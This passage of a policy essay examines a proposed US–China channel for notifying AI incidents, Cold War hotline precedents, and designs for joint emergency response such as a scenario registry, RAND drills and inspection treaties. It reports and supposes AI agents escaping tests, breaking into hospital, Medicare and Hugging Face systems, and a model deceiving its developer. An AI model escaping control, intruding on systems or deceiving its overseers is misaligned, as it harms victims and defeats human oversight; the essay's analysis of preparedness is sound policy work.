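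The hardest question may be what Beijing could do with the information. It would have to tell the hospital, and probably other hospitals with the same software. But it could also use the notice to justify sanctions against the company, or use the software flaw to attack hospitals in the United States. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. No court could enforce a rule on how notices are used, so the sender's main remedy would be to stop sending them.

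Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that the US and Chinese governments lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. He worries that either government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### Reports from each country's own companies

Washington can warn Beijing about the hospital only if the company tells Washington. Triolo therefore thinks each government must require its large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments agree on a threshold for sharing those reports.

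The United States has no federal requirement for AI developers to report AI incidents. Reports under California's law go mainly to a state emergency office, which has no role in diplomacy with China. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule is better suited to a Chinese hospital reporting an attack on its own systems than to a Chinese developer whose AI agent is attacking a hospital abroad.

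Delays inside companies can be far longer than any delay in communication between governments. OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion up to 54 days after it happened. If a similar agent had entered a Chinese portal, the two governments would have had no information about it to exchange for most of that time, even over an instant line.

The channel could also make companies less willing to report incidents. An American developer may be willing to tell its own government that it lost control of an agent, but much less willing if the government then passes the report to Beijing, where the developer's Chinese competitors might learn of it. Governments could reduce this fear by removing the company's name and sharing only what the victim needs, though Chinese officials could often guess which company was involved.

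### Reasons for distrust

Warning a rival about an AI incident gives it useful information. If an American AI agent broke into a well-defended system, China would learn from the warning what American models can do, that an American company could not control its agent, and possibly that a certain kind of software is easy to attack. A government that expects its rival to exploit this information has good reason to delay the warning.

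The receiver may distrust the warning as well. Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cyber-security at a state think tank in Beijing, describes AI in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* as a prisoner's dilemma. Countries speed up as calls to slow down grow louder, she says, because each side fears losing the initiative in computing, military AI and industrial standards. In her view, a responsible country does not use core technologies as bargaining chips or stretch the idea of national security to cut others off from the AI supply chain. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, similarly said that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*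 (2026).

The Chinese argument gained some support in November, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies had been renting these chips through data centres abroad. The Chinese government can easily see the restriction and American talk of shared risk as parts of the same policy to hold China back.

American officials have their own grievances. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most powerful AI as it claims. He suggests that China is behind because it lacks computing power rather than because it has chosen a safer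 path. Some Americans also fear that Beijing will try to win concessions by saying it is behind, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

Each side has claimed that warnings about AI benefit the other. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, and Chinese state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States.

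Li nevertheless supports a mechanism for giving notice of AI security incidents. She presents it as a way to manage competition and reduce misjudgement, which is close to what Bessent said he wanted. The two governments distrust each other's motives more than they disagree about the channel's purpose.

### Cold War hotlines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had one of his last messages read out on the radio to save time. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963. It carried typed messages rather than speech, which gave translators and leaders time to think.

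The United States and the Soviet Union first used the line in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. It gave them a way to correct misunderstandings but did not settle the dispute. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told Moscow that US aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. Two days later, Moscow used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

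A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union comes closer to what an AI channel would need. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless. An AI agreement could similarly require the country reporting an incident to stop the AI agent involved.

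In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centres, staffed day and night, which exchange written notices in fixed formats. That year they also agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. Officials sending a notice have almost nothing to decide, because the rule covers every launch. The practice of giving notice survived a severe breakdown in relations. In November 2024 Russia used the centres to warn the United States shortly before firing a new missile at Ukraine.

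A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

The record of military calls between the United States and China is worse. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in China. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Regular military contacts resumed only after the Woodside summit.

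These failures were political more than technical. Chinese officials have often argued that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast, and refusing a call is a way to show displeasure. Beijing would have less reason to refuse contact through an AI channel if technical staff ran it and most of its notices were routine. China has been willing to give such notices about missile launches. It has exchanged them with Russia under a 2009 agreement, and in September 2024 it warned the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific.

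### How much trust is enough

September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel hosted by the council, according to VOA. If so, sceptics can argue that the channel is a substitute for restraint, because it lets both governments appear to act on the danger while their companies develop AI as fast as before. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel might also encourage risk-taking if leaders come to believe that they can explain away any accident.

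The Cold War partly supports this view, since the superpowers' combined nuclear arsenals kept growing for more than twenty years after they set up the hotline. But the hotline didn't prevent restraint either, since they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within two months of setting it up. If neither government is offering to limit AI development today, giving up the channel would not lead to a limit.

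The channel could also be useful between governments that trust each other very little. Suppose Beijing finds the American agent in the hospital and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a deliberate attack. Suppose also that Washington would send a notice through the channel after 80% of accidents, and would falsely report 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents. Beijing should then lower its estimate to about 10% if it has received a notice, and raise it to about 63% if it has not.

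Now suppose that the chance of Chinese retaliation equals Beijing's suspicion, and that retaliation would do the United States 100 units of harm. Sending a notice would then do 10 units of harm on average, while silence would do 63 units times the chance that Beijing finds the agent. Washington therefore does better to send the notice if that chance is above about one in six. If the notice also gave away secrets, adding 20 units of harm, the threshold would rise to almost one half.

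Missile-launch notices easily pass this test, because each side's satellites can see the other's launches anyway. AI incidents often fail it, because even the victims may not notice them. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Services Australia and the victims Anthropic managed to reach noticed nothing. So the channel would work best for explaining accidents that the other country was likely to discover, and worst for dangers that only the sender knew about, such as a model that deceived its developer inside a laboratory.

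The calculation also assumes that notices are common enough for silence to look suspicious. On an emergency line that nobody has used for two years, silence would seem normal. The experts VOA interviewed suggested starting with an exchange of information about recent incidents. Sharing incidents that are already public would reveal neither government's secrets, and sending a few notices in each direction would show whether anyone at the other end replies.

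## Proposals for preparing a joint response to AI emergencies

A government or company that receives a warning about an AI incident has to know what to do next. AI companies mostly use their safety policies to explain how they will keep a dangerous model from doing harm, by testing it, restricting its use or holding back its release. Mengesha argues that the companies don't explain how developers, cloud providers, hospitals and governments would act together if those precautions failed.

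He still thinks prevention deserves the most effort, but doubts that it can be complete. If safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each incident, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred incidents gets through.

Developers have triggers for stricter precautions, such as the risk levels at which OpenAI adds safeguards. But each company applies its own triggers to its own models, one type of danger at a time. Mengesha finds no trigger for cases such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself, which leaves people unsure how dangerous it is.

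Joint response is underfunded because its benefits are spread widely while a few organisations pay for it, as Olson would have expected. A company can also lose by setting a trigger badly. A trigger that is too low causes false alarms, which damage the company's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while one that is too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also finds that research on losing control of AI focuses almost entirely on prevention. He distinguishes incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it. For the second kind, he wants governments to invest now in limiting what an AI could attack, because a response plan would come too late.

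Some response planning exists. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But listing these incidents does not by itself establish who would do what in response.

### How the registry would work

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. It relies on precommitment, in which each party decides and announces in advance what it will do if a stated event occurs.

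An independent technical panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios and describe the harm each could cause. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans for these scenarios. In each plan, they would specify the event that would trigger action, what they would do, and the resources set aside for it. All plans would be dated and use the same format, so that others could compare them and check them later.

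The registry's staff would check the plans for gaps and duplicated work, and suggest changes. The scenarios could be shared widely, but only the parties and the authority would see the plans, because attackers might use them to choose targets. The panel would revise the library after drills and real incidents.

Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation, time on publicly owned computers, or the right to bid for government contracts. Those with weak plans could face more audits and have to hold more capital. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would forfeit if its trigger occurred and it did not act.

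Suppose a cloud provider would lose $5 million by shutting down machines as promised, and expects to pay $2 million in damages if it leaves them running. A bond of more than $3 million makes it cheaper to keep the promise. But the bond works only if someone outside the company learns that the trigger has occurred, and in early July 2026 only OpenAI could see the alerts from its hacking tests. Bonds also give companies a reason to file plans with triggers that will hardly ever occur, so the panel would have to rate such plans lower.

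### Four plans that don't fit together

Suppose the panel writes a scenario in which an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and gets into a cloud provider's data centre. Four parties file these plans:

| Party | Trigger | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It finds its agent outside the test | Asks the cloud provider for help within 1 hour; tells the regulator within 24 hours |
| Cloud provider | A developer reports an agent in a data centre | Shuts the data centre within 1 hour and keeps it shut for 72 hours while investigators work |
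| Hospital network | It loses access to patient records | Works on paper for up to 12 hours |
| Regulator | A developer reports an escaped agent | Calls the affected parties together within 6 hours |

Each plan is reasonable by itself. The cloud provider closes its data centre because it has to stop the agent from spreading, and the hospitals plan for a short outage because they have never had one longer than a few hours. But the hospitals keep their patient records in that data centre. They lose access 2 hours after the developer finds the agent, and their paper system reaches its limit at hour 14. The data centre reopens at hour 74, so they go 60 hours with neither records nor a plan. The regulator may not meet until hour 30.

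The developer doesn't know that the hospitals use this data centre, and the cloud provider doesn't know how long the hospitals can manage on paper. Someone has to read the plans side by side to see the problem. The cheapest fix is probably for the hospitals to keep a second copy of their records elsewhere. The cloud provider could also promise to warn them before a shutdown, and the developer could call the regulator immediately.

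### Empty plans, false confidence and capture

Mengesha concedes that organisations might file detailed plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. The hospital network could promise to work on paper for five days without ever having tried it. Even the smallest version of his registry therefore includes regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. These discussions would not show whether nurses can find the paper forms, so the hospitals would also have to practise with the electronic records switched off in a few wards.

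A registry could also make people feel safer than they are. The panel might write too few scenarios and miss the real danger, as New Zealand's planners did when they prepared for influenza but not coronaviruses. Or it might write so many that nobody prepares properly for any of them. Mengesha recommends testing plans against hundreds of possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Keeping a second copy of the records does well on such a test because it helps whether an AI agent, a flood or an ordinary hacker shuts down the data centre.

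The panel could be captured by companies, which might press it to leave out scenarios that are expensive to prepare for, or by officials, who might add scenarios to enlarge their own powers. Rotating the members would only partly prevent this, since many people who understand frontier AI work for its developers or may want to. Mengesha proposes reviewing the registry's design regularly and changing it as problems appear.

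Without bonds, the filed plans would not be binding. He replies that it is better to start with a weak system now than to wait for a strong one, because institutions need time to learn, and points out that countries still have less capacity than they promised under the International Health Regulations.

That reply is convincing for the hospitals and the cloud provider, because neither wants patients to come to harm and they failed only because they didn't know each other's plans. It is much less convincing when a plan requires a company to give up something its rivals could take, such as the income from its best-selling model. Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments to support the registry, and blames the collapse of cooperation on players' uncertainty about one another. But when uncertainty about the threshold was wide, a player did better by not contributing, even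 if they were certain that everyone else would contribute, so sharing plans would not have helped.

### Three other designs

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the developer's response in the first hours of an incident. They find no agreement on which warning signs matter or when an incident becomes an emergency. Developers do most of the monitoring themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Firewalls and similar defences may not contain an advanced AI, particularly if it has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

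Under these proposals, governments and developers would agree on what counts as losing control of a model and how to detect it. Developers would set rules for raising the alarm, rehearse them, and prepare fast ways to contain a model. Governments would keep track of computing power, protect employees who report dangers, and consider making incident reports compulsory, as California and the EU already do in some cases. One country could do most of this without waiting for others. The developer in the example might then catch its agent sooner, but the hospitals' problem would remain unless they also took part in the rehearsals.

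In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an emergency platform for global shocks, including large-scale disruption in cyberspace. The platform would be a set of agreed procedures, with no permanent staff or building. When a shock occurred, the Secretary-General would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others to organise a response. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'*, a paper for the United Nations University, Day (2024) calls the proposal quite feasible but notes that governments still found it contentious. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing authority. A platform would probably act too slowly for the first day of an AI incident. It could do more in the following weeks, especially for poorer countries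 that have no AI company or testing institute to call.

A binding treaty would aim mainly to prevent emergencies. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with authority to inspect them, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. Governments would have to agree on limits, admit inspectors and accept some penalty for violations. At least the United States and China would have to join, and before long so would every country that could host a very large data centre.

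Older treaties show that the success of inspections depends heavily on where inspectors may go. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The convention also took more than four years after signature to enter into force. Inspectors could count the chips in an AI data centre fairly easily, but would find it harder to tell what the chips were computing.

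| Design | What it requires | Who would have to agree | Effect in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario Response Registry | Filed plans, a reviewing body and drills | One government and willing organisations | Could reveal the gap beforehand |
| RAND's proposals | Shared definitions, alarm rules and ways to contain a model | Developers and their own governments | Could stop the agent sooner |
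| UN emergency platform | Procedures for calling parties together | Most UN members | Could organise outside help after the first days |
| Treaty with inspections | Limits on AI, access for inspectors and penalties | At least the United States and China | Might prevent the escape, but would leave the gap |

Even before the incidents of 2026, American specialists had limited optimism about the feasibility of such measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports this finding from an early 2025 survey of 24 specialists about eleven kinds of legal and policy measures.

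### One authority or many

Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and recommends polycentric governance, with many overlapping bodies. One country could set up its own registry, two allies could link theirs, or a group of AI companies could run a trial. These efforts would need compatible procedures so that they could join up later, but the procedures wouldn't have to be identical.

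He draws on Elinor Ostrom, who spent years studying American police forces. She found that small and medium-sized departments often served residents better than large ones in everyday work such as patrols, while large ones did better at specialised work such as crime laboratories. Ostrom later argued that people need not wait for a global treaty to act on climate change, because local action brings some benefits immediately and others can learn from it. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor preferred a loose set of agreements to one comprehensive treaty. Governments could adapt a loose set more easily and form different groups for different problems, though the agreements might contradict one another.

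Several bodies are also less likely to all make the same mistake. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reviews evidence that groups with varied knowledge solve problems better, and tend to do worse when their members' judgements are highly correlated. If five national registries each had an independent 60% chance of spotting the hospitals' problem, the chance that at least one would spot it would be about 99%. If four of them copied the first, it would still be 60%.

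But five registries can't do much about a careless developer in a sixth country. Containing an escaped agent is close to a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends mostly on the least careful country. A central authority could apply the same rules everywhere. It could also give one clear order in an emergency, when several bodies might give conflicting ones. For similar reasons, Albert Einstein called in 1948 for a world government to control nuclear weapons.

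Day sees the appeal of a central body but thinks it is politically out of reach. He also thinks it would be unwise, because small groups of men made most of the decisions that have put humanity in danger. He cites research in which varied groups of amateurs found better solutions than small groups of experts. This is a good argument for letting many people help write the plans, but it has little bearing on who should order a data centre to shut down at short notice. Each country would do well to give one office that power in advance.

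Stephen Davies, a historian at a British free-market think tank, would rely much less on governments. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' announcement of his 2024 book *Apocalypse Next*, he compares preparing for catastrophes to buying insurance against an almost infinite loss. But he wants businesses, families and individuals to share the work with governments, try different approaches and improve them gradually. He considers trying to predict events a waste of time and prefers flexible systems that "fail well". He cites the inflexibility of Britain's National Health Service during Covid-19 as a warning against central planning.

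Markets could solve part of the hospitals' problem if hospitals knew that their cloud provider planned to close for 72 hours. Other providers would sell them a second copy of their records, and an insurer could charge less to hospitals that bought one. But a provider has little reason to advertise such a plan, and nobody pays a developer to warn its rivals. The health service is also weak evidence, because New Zealand's early success against Covid-19 depended on border closures and quarantine, which no market would have supplied.

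### What the drills found

RAND has run dozens of exercises on AI emergencies since the spring of 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of the earliest. In each two-hour exercise, participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyber-attack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had acted by themselves and were spreading around the world.

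The participants gave incompatible advice depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. By guessing wrong in the first week, the United States could have lost the partner it needed in the second. Real attacks can remain unexplained for that long. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only a week after it ended.

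Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But the participants thought that the government was poorly equipped to shut down selected machines, and that it would need help from the companies that made and ran them, many of which were abroad. Most of the people who could analyse a rogue AI also worked in the private sector. The participants wanted a detailed plan and believed the government had none.

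About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and the rest were current or former officials. The scenario was also deliberately extreme. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what informed people think is missing than of how a real government would perform.

In seven later games, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploited American anger over AI and lost jobs, then attacked AI facilities. Players again struggled to decide in time who was responsible. They noted that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies, and that the United States and its allies lacked ways to respond jointly.

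RAND has also tested other emergencies. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) had 119 participants respond to a simulated pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, whose scenarios include one about European energy and another about the Korean peninsula. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption.

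An earlier exercise came closer to the joint planning that Mengesha proposes, because companies took part. In June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from US agencies and industry spent four hours on a simulated attack on an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. It was the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector and contributed to a voluntary guide for sharing information about AI security incidents.

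AI companies also rehearse by themselves. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* cites an October 2026 Axios report that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately preparing for a major incident, such as a cyber-attack that cut off electricity or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises. Much of the reported planning concerns how the public and politicians would react, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* adds that it includes how to educate Congress afterwards. Hospitals would not learn from such a rehearsal how long their data centre might stay shut.
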